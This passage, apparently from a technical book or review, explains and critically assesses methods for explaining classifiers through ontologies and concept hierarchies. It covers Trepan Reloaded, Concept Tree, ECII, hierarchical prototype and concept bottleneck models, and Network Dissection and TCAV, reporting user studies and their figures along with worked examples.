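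The scores depend on how much detail the ontology's writer includes. If the writer adds "married" and "unmarried" under marital status, the total rises to 15 and both variables have four subconcepts. Marital status then scores 0.077 and gender 0.051, which reverses the choice, although the applicants and the classifier have not changed.

The preference for general terms also has weaker support than it seems. Confalonieri and colleagues expected general concepts to be easier to understand because people know them better, citing Rosch and colleagues' work on basic objects. But that work found the advantage at the basic level, in the middle of a taxonomy. In the formula, a concept's weight keeps rising past that level as the concept becomes more general.

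### How well people read the trees

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one neural network on a public set of loan applications and another on records of heart patients from Cleveland. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with Trepan, and three more with Trepan Reloaded, using ontologies they had written themselves. This gave six pairs of trees.

The study recruited 63 volunteers among students, friends and acquaintances. Twenty-eight had doctorates and 47 already knew something about decision trees, so the group was hardly typical of loan applicants. Each participant worked with trees from one domain and did not know which ones had been built using an ontology.

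The study had four tasks. In the classification task, participants used a tree to find the outcome for a described person. In the inspection task, they judged statements such as the claim that a male applicant's education affects his eligibility. They also compared pairs of trees for ease of understanding. Finally, they looked for an action that would change an unfavourable outcome, such as a loan refusal for a man with three children.

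| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Finding an action | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

Participants also felt more confident with the ontology trees and rated them easier to understand. Those trees were slightly less complex, but the ontology still had an effect on the classification and inspection tasks after the researchers controlled for complexity. In the action task, they found the gain in correct answers in the loan domain.

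These results come from only six pairs of trees. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and for the complexity of the trees, but not for other chance differences between trees. The results are therefore good evidence that similar people would also do better with these particular trees, but weaker evidence that another ontology would produce trees as easy to read.

The questions also covered only the tree, so an answer that matched it counted as correct even where the network would have decided differently. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a similar test, in which 46 graduate students answered questions about a tree and a list of rules, both extracted from a classifier of diabetes risk. They did at least as well with the tree, although it was much larger. A pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020) came closer to what an applicant needs, because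 it showed people a surrogate tree and asked how they expected the underlying classifier to behave.

### The case for giving up some fidelity

The ontology trees agreed with the networks slightly less often, with average fidelity falling from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. Confalonieri and colleagues argued that in many applications the gain in understanding would more than make up for this. They added that designers could use an ontology to adapt the level of detail to the audience, so that a doctor and a patient would see different versions of the same explanation.

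A rough calculation supports them, at least for predicting outputs. Suppose a reader's mistakes are unrelated to the cases where the tree and the network disagree. A reader who applies the Trepan Reloaded loan tree correctly 94% of the time will then predict the network correctly in 0.94 × 0.9264 + 0.06 × 0.0736 = 87.5% of cases. The second term covers cases where a mistake cancels a disagreement, which is possible because there are only two outcomes. For the Trepan tree, with 87% of readings correct, the figure is 81.6%. The gain from better reading far outweighs the loss of fidelity, although the reading scores pool both domains.

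The same argument does not apply to finding an action, because fidelity measures agreement on applicants as they are, and an action changes the applicant. A tree might split on marital status only because married applicants in the data tend to have longer credit histories. If an unmarried applicant marries, he moves to another branch of the tree, but his credit history is the same and the network may still refuse him. The rise from 49% to 67% means that more people found a change that works in the tree. The researchers would have had to rerun the network on the changed case to learn whether the change works there too.

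### Different reasons at nearly the same fidelity

The small loan tree built with the ontology included a test on gender. In the researchers' ontology, gender was a more general concept than being married or self-employed, so the adjusted gain favoured it. The tree left out credit history and education because the ontology had no concepts for them, which made their adjusted gain zero. Even so, average fidelity across the three loan trees fell by only 0.11 percentage points.

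Trees that agree with a classifier almost equally often can therefore give applicants different reasons whenever variables carry overlapping information. If the network relied heavily on credit history, a tree without that variable could still match most of its decisions by using variables correlated with it. A lender that took the reasons in its refusal notices from that tree could break the American rule that those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered.

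The test on gender is just as hard to interpret. Confalonieri and colleagues noted that gender might be an undesirable basis for a loan decision and suggested that extracted trees could help people identify such bias. A tree can raise the suspicion of bias, but gender's position in the tree is poor evidence of how much the network relied on it, because a formula that favors general concepts helped put it there. Rerunning the network with only the applicants' gender changed would give better evidence.

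A bank could avoid the most obvious omissions by making sure every input column has a concept in the ontology before it extracts the tree. The weighting would still disfavor some variables for reasons unrelated to the network. Showing the Trepan tree alongside the ontology tree would at least let a reader see where the two trees' reasons differ.

### A replication with other trees

Majlinda Llugiqi (2022) repeated the user study with 234 participants for her master's thesis at TU Wien, *Improving decision trees with domain ontologies*. She used data on heart disease, breast cancer, hepatitis and kidney disease. She wrote small ontologies for the heart and breast cancer data as the original researchers had, and extracted others from SNOMED-CT, a large medical terminology that standardises health records.

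Information content did not work with the SNOMED-CT ontologies because the concepts for the variables had no narrower concepts beneath them, and they all scored zero in Llugiqi's calculation. If she had counted the empty concept, as in the original example, they would all have received the same weight, and the ontology would not have influenced the choice between them. She replaced information content with a "relevance score", which depends on how many links a concept has to others and how close it is to a well-connected concept above it.

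| Correct answers | Trepan | Hand-made ontology, information content | SNOMED-CT, relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Inspection | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Finding an action | 43% | 40% | 61% |

The original method's gains in accuracy did not reappear. With the hand-made ontologies, participants gave fewer correct answers on all three tasks and rated the trees slightly harder to understand, though they answered the classification and inspection questions faster. The comparison is not exact, because the hand-made ontologies covered only heart disease and breast cancer, while the averages for Trepan include the other two diseases. But the 12-point drop in accuracy on the inspection task is hard to reconcile with a broad benefit from general terms.

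Llugiqi concluded that users found the SNOMED-CT trees more understandable and answered more questions about them correctly, but her figures show a gain only for finding an action, where correct answers rose by 18 points. Users did slightly worse with the SNOMED-CT trees than with Trepan on classification and inspection, and rated the two nearly equally understandable.

Results in the thesis also suggest that a one-point change in fidelity means little on data of this size. With the hand-made ontologies, fidelity rose from 73.3% to 90.3% for heart disease and fell from 74.5% to 67.3% for breast cancer. The heart data cover only 303 patients, so the original drop of 1.08 points would be about three people even if the researchers had tested the tree on all of them.

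### Keeping related variables together

An ontology can also group variables instead of ranking them. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) assign every variable to exactly one group and let each test in the tree use variables from only one group. They were concerned that a surrogate often picks one variable arbitrarily from several that carry similar information, which produces a tree that looks simple but makes the chosen variable seem more important than it is.

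This matters most for m-of-n tests, the compound tests that Trepan allows. One such test might lead to a loan being refused if at least two of these conditions hold: more than two missed payments, income below 20,000, and less than three years of credit history. A reader has to keep in mind several combinations of conditions that have little in common. Under Concept Tree, a test on payment history could combine recent and older late payments but could not include income.

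Renard and colleagues tried the method on FRED-MD, a database of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. Their classifier, a set of 200 decision trees that vote, predicted whether unemployment would fall. One version of Concept Tree used the eight categories in the database's documentation, such as "labour market" and "housing". Another formed groups automatically from variables with a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative. The table gives each surrogate's average fidelity and its standard deviation over five rounds of testing:

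| Size of each test | Trepan | Expert categories | Correlated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 74% ± 7 | 65% ± 9 | 71% ± 6 |
| Up to three | 72% ± 6 | 76% ± 4 | 75% ± 5 |
| Up to five | 71% ± 4 | 73% ± 2 | 71% ± 8 |

The spread is too wide to rank the methods, as the researchers acknowledged. Expert categories with one variable per test gave the lowest figure, possibly because the method allows each group only once on any path through the tree, so a path in that setting can include just one labour-market variable. The researchers thought this restriction was probably too severe.

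In the top three tests of the ordinary Trepan tree, eight of the nine variables concerned the labour market, but nothing in the tree showed this. One branch used civilian employment and the neighbouring branch used total nonfarm employees, as if they were separate reasons. The correlated version put both in the same group, so a reader can see that they are nearly interchangeable.

Concept Tree puts every variable in a group, even if it is the only member, so it avoids the kind of omission that affected credit history in the loan tree. The choice of groups still shapes the explanation, much as the heading "payment history" changed the leading reason on a refusal notice. Automatic groups also have no names, so someone has to work out what their members have in common. It is unknown whether ordinary users would find these trees easier to understand, because the researchers relied on the judgement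 of economic experts and did not test readers.

### Describing groups of photographs with Wikipedia categories

An engineer can look for ontology terms that describe the photographs the bird classifier puts in each class, even though the classifier has no columns to match with an ontology. Concept induction does this by searching a hierarchy for terms that fit one set of examples and not another. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) used a hierarchy of about 1.86 million Wikipedia categories. People had already tagged the objects in each photograph. The researchers linked these tags to Wikipedia pages, and then to the categories containing those pages.

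A program called ECII then scored the categories. The score that worked best in pilot tests was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the photographs fitting a term that belong to the target set, and recall is the share of the target set that fits the term:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are eight kitchens and eight offices. If "kitchen appliances" fits seven kitchens and one office, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 7/8. If "household goods" fits all eight kitchens and six offices, its recall is 1, its precision is 8/14 and its F1 score is 0.73. Being general therefore does not raise a term's F1 score if the term also fits the other set, whereas Trepan Reloaded favors a term simply for being general.

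In the first experiment, Widmer and colleagues made 45 pairs of image sets, such as bedrooms and parks, and described each difference with up to seven terms. Participants saw two descriptions at a time and chose the more accurate one. Some descriptions came from ECII, some from three people who had looked at the pictures, and some from ECII after the researchers had shuffled the images between the two sets. The 296 people in the analysis chose the human description over ECII's 87% of the time, and ECII's over the shuffled one 87% of the time. For poolrooms and driveways, participants chose ECII's description over the human one by 75 choices to 23, but for valleys and yards they chose even the shuffled version more often than ECII's.

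In a later extension, *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), participants again preferred human descriptions, followed by those from the language model GPT-4 and then ECII's. These preferences reflect how well the words describe photographs. The 2022 experiment had no classifier, only two sets of images representing the output of an imagined one, so nobody could judge whether a description was faithful to a classifier's decisions.

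The second experiment in Widmer and colleagues did use a real classifier, which decided from a photograph's object tags whether the scene was, for example, a kitchen. The researchers sorted the photographs by whether the classifier had been right, then generated terms for the differences between groups, such as between scenes it had mistaken for kitchens and scenes it had correctly rejected. They showed 100 participants two groups of photographs with one description and asked which group the description fitted.

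In the first experiment, ECII's terms tended to be broad themes, while people named specific objects. For the second experiment, the researchers used published ratings of how concrete words are to remove ECII's more abstract terms. General and abstract are different properties ("animal" is general but concrete), but this is another sign that moving up a hierarchy does not reliably lead to the words people would choose.

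The researchers measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for about 84% correct by someone who favours neither answer. ECII's terms clearly helped, with values between 1.68 and 2.06, but human terms gave higher values in all four comparisons. Widmer and colleagues concluded that ECII could help analysts detect a classifier's errors. However, the participants did not have to find any errors, because the researchers had already used the correct labels to separate the misclassified photographs.

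A term can also pick out the right group without naming what the classifier used. Suppose the offices mistaken for kitchens all contain both a microwave oven and a countertop. "Kitchen appliances" would then describe them well even if the classifier relied entirely on the countertop. In this case, an engineer with access to the classifier could check, because it was a logistic regression, which gives each object tag a readable weight.

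## Explaining an image label through its broader classes

A hierarchy can also explain the label a classifier gives a single photograph. A user who has never heard of a capuchin learns from "an animal, a primate and, more exactly, a capuchin" that it is a kind of primate. Many image classifiers get such chains from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into entries and links each entry to broader ones through the relation "is a kind of". ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs, organises its 1,000 classes by WordNet, so each class comes with a list of broader classes.

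The steps in the chain can have different reasons, because the alternatives change at each step. Fur distinguishes a capuchin from a truck, while face colour and body build distinguish it from an orangutan. A single list of reasons for "capuchin" mixes both kinds of evidence, and most users want only one.

### Image patches as reasons at each level

Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, built a classifier that gives separate reasons for its decision at each level of a taxonomy. They arranged 15 ImageNet classes in the taxonomy and gave every branching point its own prototypes, eight for each branch. In their paper, a prototype is a small patch from a training photograph, such as part of a wheel, rather than a typical member of a category, as in Rosch and Mervis's work.

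A neural network first turns a photograph into a grid of patches, each described by 32 numbers. The classifier then finds the patch closest to each prototype and scores the match:

similarity = log(1 + 1/(d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the patch and the prototype, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scores at a branching point determine which branch is chosen. Training rewards correct labels, pulls patches towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. Every few rounds, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a photograph of its class, so that users can view it.

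In one published example, the classifier labelled a forklift a vehicle mainly because of a wheel, although it had seen no forklifts in training. A siren would be a better reason than a wheel for the narrower label "ambulance", because pickups and sports cars also have wheels.

The classifier multiplies probabilities along the path from a broad class to a specific one. If it gives 0.9 to "animal", 0.8 to "primate" among animals and 0.7 to "capuchin" among primates, the probability of "capuchin" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. A user who wants more certainty can stop at "primate", which has a probability of 0.72. Hase and colleagues point out that someone who can't tell whether an object is a pistol or an assault rifle may only need to know that it is a gun.

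### Trees built from a network's own weights

The hierarchy can also come from the network. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, introduced neural-backed decision trees, which start from the last layer of a trained classifier. That layer holds one row of weights for each class. For each class, the classifier multiplies the weights by the corresponding numbers that describe the photograph and adds up the products. It then picks the class with the largest total. Classes with similar rows therefore get similar totals.

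The method treats the rows as points in space. It joins the closest points into a group, then keeps joining the closest groups until they form a single tree. Wan and colleagues then train the network with an extra penalty for sending a photograph down the wrong branch. On ImageNet, the resulting model was correct 75.30% of the time, within two percentage points of an ordinary network.

One version of the tree follows the likelier branch at each point, and another multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the label with the highest product. These methods can give different labels. For example, if "animal" has a probability of 0.55 but no single animal gets more than a fifth of that, the likeliest animal has at most 0.11. If "vehicle" has 0.45 and "ambulance" gets 90% of that, "ambulance" has 0.405. The first version returns an animal, while the second returns "ambulance" even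 though "animal" is the likelier broad class.

The inner nodes of such a tree start without names. Wan and colleagues looked up the narrowest WordNet entry that covers all the classes below a node, such as "mammal" for cats and dogs. They treated this name as a hypothesis and tested it on kinds of object that were not in the training data. If a branch means "animal", for example, photographs of elephants should go down it. Most photographs of animals that were not in the training data did go down that branch. Wan and colleagues could name every node in a tree for ten classes, but only some nodes in the tree for ImageNet.

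The elephant test can't show whether a branch responds to animals or to things that usually appear with them. Elephants stand on grass and earth, as many other animals do, so a branch that responded to the ground would also pass. Wan and colleagues found that the decisions depended on context, shape and colour as well as on the type of object. Photographs of animals in garages would be a harder test.

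A less accurate network produced a tree that grouped cats, frogs and airplanes together, while a network four points more accurate produced one that separated animals from vehicles. Wan and colleagues concluded that interpretability improves with accuracy, but two networks are weak evidence for that. The first tree is also useful, because an engineer needs to know if a network treats frogs and airplanes alike, and a hierarchy taken from WordNet would have hidden this.

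### Any classifier can output "animal"

A broader label does not show that a classifier used the broader class. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives 0.5 to "capuchin", 0.3 to "orangutan" and 0.2 to "car". A few lines of code can add up the primates and print "primate, 0.8". The same code can print "things whose names begin with C, 0.7". Code can compute such a sum for any group of labels, whether or not the classifier uses that group, so the primate score is no better evidence that the classifier sorts photographs by zoology than the second score is that it sorts them alphabetically.

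Hase and colleagues ran this comparison. They trained a flat version of their classifier, with no taxonomy, and got its broader labels by adding up probabilities. They also tested an ordinary network called VGG-16. The last column covers kinds of object that were not in the training data, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time:

| Classifier | Exact class | Broader class | Broader class, unfamiliar objects |
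|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.19% | 92.83% | 62.31% |
| Flat prototypes | 81.60% | 92.56% | 60.17% |
| Hierarchical prototypes | 82.61% | 93.57% | 62.16% |

The taxonomy made almost no difference to how often the broader label was right, but it did change how the classifier arrived at that label. In the hierarchical version, the probability of "capuchin" includes the probability of "animal" as a factor, so anything that lowers the probability of "animal" also lowers that of "capuchin". In the flat version, the classifier calculates the probability of "animal" afterwards by adding up the probabilities of the narrower classes within it. Users can't tell the two versions apart by comparing their outputs, so it is worth checking whether a newer design uses the broader class's probability to compute the narrower one's.

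### Two levels of concepts for two levels of label

In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) wanted explanations that move from the general to the specific. For example, a photograph shows a bird, and its soft grey back suggests a chickadee. Their system, HIL-CBM, is a concept bottleneck model, which means it computes its labels from named concepts. It has one layer of concepts for broad classes such as "dog" and another for exact classes such as "Tibetan mastiff", each with its own classifier.

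The language model GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broad ones and listed visible features for the broad classes. Nobody labelled photographs with these features. The training signal comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The first stage of training minimises

concept loss = mismatch with CLIP + 0.7 × difference between heat maps

A heat map marks the areas of the photograph that most affect a layer's concepts. The second term pushes both layers to respond to the same area, so that "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff" both depend on the part of the picture with the dog in it. The two classifiers then learn separately, under a penalty that leaves each label depending on only a few concepts. In the last stage they train together on

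label loss = broad-label error + exact-label error + 0.1 × path error

The path error is large when the two answers don't form a valid pair, as with "cat" and "golden retriever".

| System | ImageNet, exact | ImageNet, broad | Birds, exact | Birds, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, no concepts | 74.36% | 82.46% | 75.92% | 83.78% |
| Earlier model with one level of concepts | 71.95% | – | 74.31% | – |
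| HIL-CBM | 75.54% | 81.50% | 75.35% | 83.08% |

Having more concepts does not fully explain HIL-CBM's gain over the earlier model. When Xie and colleagues gave the earlier model as many concepts as HIL-CBM has in total, its ImageNet accuracy rose only to 72.09%.

But the chickadee explanation does not describe how HIL-CBM computes a label. The classifier for exact classes receives only the lower layer of concepts, not the answer "bird" from the classifier for broad classes. The two classifiers share a network and some training but otherwise run separately. Even after the joint training, their labels were consistent for only 84.40% of ImageNet photographs, so for about one in six the user would see a broad label that contradicts the exact one.

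The broad classifier is also less accurate than simply looking up the parent class of the predicted exact label. On ImageNet photographs, the lookup gives the right broad class 87.77% of the time, compared with 81.50% for the broad classifier. For birds, the figures are 84.32% and 83.08%. Any case for using the broad classifier therefore has to rest on the reasons it supplies.

Xie and colleagues tested those reasons on 50 people recruited online, who rated explanations of 35 photographs from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM's two-level explanations averaged 3.39 for how much they helped participants understand the label, compared with 2.85 for the earlier model's. For accuracy, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. Participants could not know what the network had used, so the accuracy rating measures how plausible the explanations looked. Participants also did not have to predict the system's answers.

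If the program gets both the broad class and the exact class wrong, a user can correct the broad class and have the program rule out every exact class outside it. Xie and colleagues show this with examples and leave a quantitative test for later work.

### Finding narrower concepts inside broad ones

Labelling photographs with broad concepts takes far less work than labelling them with narrow ones. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with broad labels such as "contains vegetables" and look for narrower concepts that a network has learned without labels for them. Their starting classifier represents each concept in a photograph with a probability and 16 other numbers. Those numbers for "contains vegetables" may differ between photographs of onions and photographs of carrots, even if nobody labelled the onions or carrots.

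Hill and colleagues look for such differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent these numbers using only a few active units out of many. Each unit may correspond to a narrower concept, and the photographs that activate it become labelled examples of that concept. They do this separately for photographs with and without vegetables.

They then train a new classifier, called a HiCEM, on both levels of concept. It works out the broad concept from the narrow ones:

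p(vegetables) = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among the concepts that can occur only with vegetables, and p⁻ is the highest among those that can occur only without them. If p⁺ is 0.9 (for "onions") and p⁻ is 0.2, the probability of vegetables is ½ (0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. The training loss is the error on the label plus ten times the error on the concepts. During training, the program replaces each concept's predicted value with the true one a quarter of the time, so that the classifier learns to respond to corrections.

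In a HiCEM, the broad and narrow concepts do depend on each other, but the formula assumes that the narrow concepts cover everything in the broad one. If the list has onions and carrots but no parsnips, the classifier will get a photograph of parsnips wrong, either by missing the vegetables or by reporting a different one. Corrections have a similar flaw, because when a user confirms that there are onions, the program sets every other vegetable to zero, even though many recipes use onions and carrots together.

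A HiCEM was almost as accurate as the classifier it started from, with 78% against 79% on ImageNet photographs and 74% against 76% on birds. On five smaller datasets, Hill and colleagues compared the discovered concepts with labels they had held back. A photograph with a given concept scored higher for it than a photograph without it between 85% and 93% of the time, depending on the dataset. These figures cover only discovered concepts that matched a known one fairly well, because the researchers dropped the others before training the HiCEM.

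The ImageNet experiment used 55 broad WordNet entries, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", and a program named each discovered concept with one of 20,000 common words. Twenty volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and relatives, then judged the names. They accepted the name as an example of the broad concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of answers, against 4.0% for random words. They said a photograph showed the named thing in 54.8% of answers, against 0.9% for random photographs. The names therefore fit much better than chance, but a user who trusted them would often read about an object that is not in the picture.

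Correcting the concept predictions gives better evidence that the classifier uses these concepts. When Hill and colleagues replaced its predictions for discovered concepts with the true values, its labels generally became more accurate, although correcting a few concepts had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Adding up probabilities after classification could not produce this improvement, because changing a sum does not change the label. The label can still depend on other information in the 16 numbers, so a correct name does not explain everything a concept contributes.

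### A path from "animal" to "cat"

In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) explain an image's label with concepts calculated from embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers that CLIP produces from photographs. They represent a class by the average embedding of its photographs, and a broader class by the average of the classes just below it. Each concept is the difference between a class's embedding and its parent's. For example, the difference between "polar bear" and "bear" might stand for white fur.

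With three numbers in place of 768, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "cat" (1, 1, 1). The step from animal to mammal is then (0, 1, 0), and the step from mammal to cat is (0, 0, 1). A photograph with the embedding (0.9, 1.1, 0.8) is exactly

0.9 × animal + 1.1 × (mammal − animal) + 0.8 × (cat − mammal)

The three multipliers are the explanation, and a simple classifier computes the label from them.

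With thousands of concepts, a program has to search for the right ones. A standard search picks the concept that best matches the photograph, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. It may pick unrelated classes, such as "animal" and then "vehicle". Nguyen and colleagues restrict each step to children of the previously chosen class. Their program also keeps several partial paths open, so it can still find a good path after a bad choice near the top. Only the final classifier needs training, since the concepts are computed as averages.

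Explanations scored higher the more closely their concepts matched the correct class's path in WordNet's hierarchy. The method scored higher than the other interpretable methods on ImageNet, a ten-class subset of it and a set of 100 classes, while its label accuracy stayed competitive. With only a few photographs per class, it also labelled more images correctly than those methods. Part of its advantage on explanations is built in, because a program that can only move along valid paths will match valid paths more often. The score does not measure whether people find the steps meaningful.

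The arithmetic works for any hierarchy, even an absurd one. If "things whose names begin with C" is the average of cats, cars and cups, then a cat is that average plus the difference between a cat and the average. A sensible hierarchy helps the search, which goes wrong more often when the members of a group lie far apart. Running the method on a shuffled hierarchy would show how much the real one contributes.

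### Whether networks form broader classes themselves

All these designs impose a hierarchy or look for one. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, studied ordinary classifiers that learn from exact labels alone. (A hypernym is a word for a broader class.) They trained networks of several standard designs on ImageNet, stopped after each pass through the data, and translated the predicted classes into broader ones. Since broad classes are easier to guess, they measured progress by

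gain = (accuracy now − accuracy by chance) / (best accuracy − accuracy by chance)

Suppose accuracy is 40% by chance, 95% at best and 84% after the first pass. The gain is then (84 − 40)/(95 − 40) = 0.8. As a control, they also put the classes into random groups of the same sizes as the WordNet groups. The gain for random groups is the same as for exact classes, so any faster gain for the WordNet groups must come from what their members have in common.

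The network came close to its best accuracy on the WordNet groups within the first few passes through the training data, well before it did so on the exact classes. This answers the alphabet objection, at least for early training. The probabilities of classes that begin with C can also be added up, but the network does not learn to recognise those classes as a group before it learns them individually. Malashin and colleagues suggest that the network learns broad classes first because their members share features, which therefore appear more often in training.

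This pattern can disappear late in training. Once a network classifies all its training photographs correctly, the classes in its last layer tend to spread out until each is about equally far from all the others, so that a sparrow is no closer to a robin than to a truck. The network may have relied on "bird" while it was learning but retain little trace of it in that layer. A tree built from the layer's weights would then have little information about which classes belong together.

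Other evidence comes from networks that did not train on a fixed list of classes. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matthew Olson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to DINOv2, a vision network that learns from unlabelled photographs, and reported that the network's internal activity reflects ImageNet's hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues found that most branches of WordNet form tight clusters in CLIP's embeddings, and that the step from a parent to a child is nearly at right angles to the parent, as in the cat example. The right angles are weaker evidence than the clusters because each parent is the average of its children, so the steps from it to them sum to zero. This pulls the typical angle towards 90 degrees whatever CLIP has learned.

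None of this shows that a network's labels depend on a signal for "animal". Images of animals often share fur, eyes and grassy backgrounds, and a network that responded to each of these separately would still place the images close together.

### Choosing the hierarchy

WordNet groups things by dictionary meaning and biology, which often don't match how they look. A dolphin is a mammal but looks more like a shark than like a cat, so there may be no true visual reason for the label "mammal". Xie and colleagues left out "animal" because features such as breathing are hard to see in a photograph. They also left out levels such as "canine" because the words can be unfamiliar or the features too similar to those of "dog". Wan and colleagues' demonstration describes a cat as an animal, a chordate and a carnivore. Few people know the word "chordate", and "carnivore" can lead people to guess wrongly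 about the giant panda, which belongs to that biological order but lives on bamboo.

A class can also have more than one parent in WordNet, so there may be several correct paths to the same label. Nguyen and colleagues count an explanation as right if it matches any of them. They warn that a poor hierarchy can produce wrong explanations. This risk matters more when no curated hierarchy exists and a language model has to write one.

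The best grouping for a user may not appear in any taxonomy. Someone picking mushrooms cares most about which ones are poisonous, but the genus *Amanita* includes both the edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap. If a classifier gives 0.7 to Caesar's mushroom and 0.3 to the death cap, "*Amanita*, 1.0" is correct but dangerously reassuring. "Poisonous, 0.3" is far more useful, even though it is only a sum of class probabilities and doesn't show how the classifier works.

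## Testing a trained network for concepts that people have named

Most image classifiers learn only from exact labels and aren't designed around concepts such as "striped" or "water". An engineer may still want to know whether a trained classifier relies on such a concept, for example whether the bird classifier recognises ducks by the water around them. One approach is to run the network on a probe dataset, a collection of photographs in which people have already marked the concepts, and see whether the network's activity matches those marks.

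### Naming single units

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a concept in a single unit of the network. For each photograph, a unit produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever it responds strongly. The method marks those areas and compares them with the outlines that people have drawn around birds, chairs, sky and so on:

overlap = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both)

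The counts cover the whole probe dataset. Suppose a unit is active on 300,000 pixels, people have labelled 500,000 pixels "bird", and 200,000 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 200,000 / 600,000 = 0.33. The unit is named after the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

With a cutoff that low, a unit can be named "bird" even if 95% of the pixels that are active or labelled "bird" are not both. One reason for a low cutoff is that a unit that responds to beaks will cover only a small part of each outlined bird. But "bird" would be a poor name for that unit, and the overlap alone does not distinguish it from one that responds weakly to many things.

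### Fitting a direction for a concept

A network may also spread a concept over many units, so that no single unit matches it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, can test for such concepts. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", an engineer collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the output of one layer. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of outputs. The concept's vector, v, is the direction in which the classifier's "striped" score rises fastest.

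Next, the engineer takes photographs of zebras and works out how the network's zebra score would change if the layer's numbers moved a tiny step along v. This is the derivative of the zebra score in the direction v:

slope(x) = (gradient of the zebra score at photograph x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. If 80 of 100 have one, the score is 0.8.

People can easily read 0.8 as the strength of the concept's influence, but it only measures how consistently the slope points the same way. Two invented networks with the same score show the difference:

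| | Slope for 80 photographs | Slope for 20 photographs | TCAV score | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.01 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.19 |
| Network B | 5 | −0.01 | 0.8 | 4.00 |

Stripes barely affect most of network A's zebra scores, and a step towards "striped" lowers them on average. In network B, the same step raises zebra scores substantially.

The problem is worst in a network's last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. The slope is then the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 or 0 for almost any direction, including one fitted to a meaningless collection of pictures.

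TCAV can also miss a large effect because it measures only the effect of a tiny step. Suppose the zebra score rises with the stripe signal until the signal reaches 5 and then levels off, and every zebra photograph has a signal of 8. All the slopes are zero, so the TCAV score is zero too, although the zebra score would fall sharply without the stripes. The same problem arose with LIME for the applicant who had six missed payments.

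### Same network, different photographs

Both methods depend on the probe dataset, which engineers often choose because it is one of the few with concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much that choice matters. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 photographs from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

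Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the names that Network Dissection gave to 123 units when it used two different datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the units, the names were very different. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Both names could be partly right, since a unit can respond to more than one concept, but when the researchers checked a unit against its name from the other dataset, the overlap was usually below the 0.04 cutoff.

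They also fitted TCAV directions for 32 concepts in each dataset and compared the two directions for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was about 0.08, close to the average of about 0 expected for random directions in a layer with hundreds of numbers, so the two "rock" directions, for instance, had almost nothing in common. Yet most of the directions detected their concepts fairly well in the dataset they came from.

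Two directions can both detect a concept and still lead to opposite conclusions about its influence. Suppose every striped photograph raises two of the network's numbers, a and b, by the same amount. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both detect stripes without error, the first through a and the second through b, even though their cosine similarity is 0. If the zebra score rises with a and does not depend on b, the TCAV score is 1 along (1, 0) and 0 along (0, 1). Which direction the fitting procedure finds may depend on small chance differences in the photographs.

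A third kind of explanation uses only the concepts that people have marked in each photograph, and fits a weighted sum of them to the classifier's outputs. For the label "hockey arena", the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the photographs came from the ADE20k collection, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. For "cornfield", the top five concepts with Pascal included "dog". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so there is far more chance of finding a link with dogs in Pascal.

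Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, although they concede that there are few to choose from. They tested only one scene classifier, so the share of units whose names change with the probe dataset may differ for other classifiers. But the classifier stayed the same throughout, so an explanation that changed with the probe photographs at least partly reflects those photographs.

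### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

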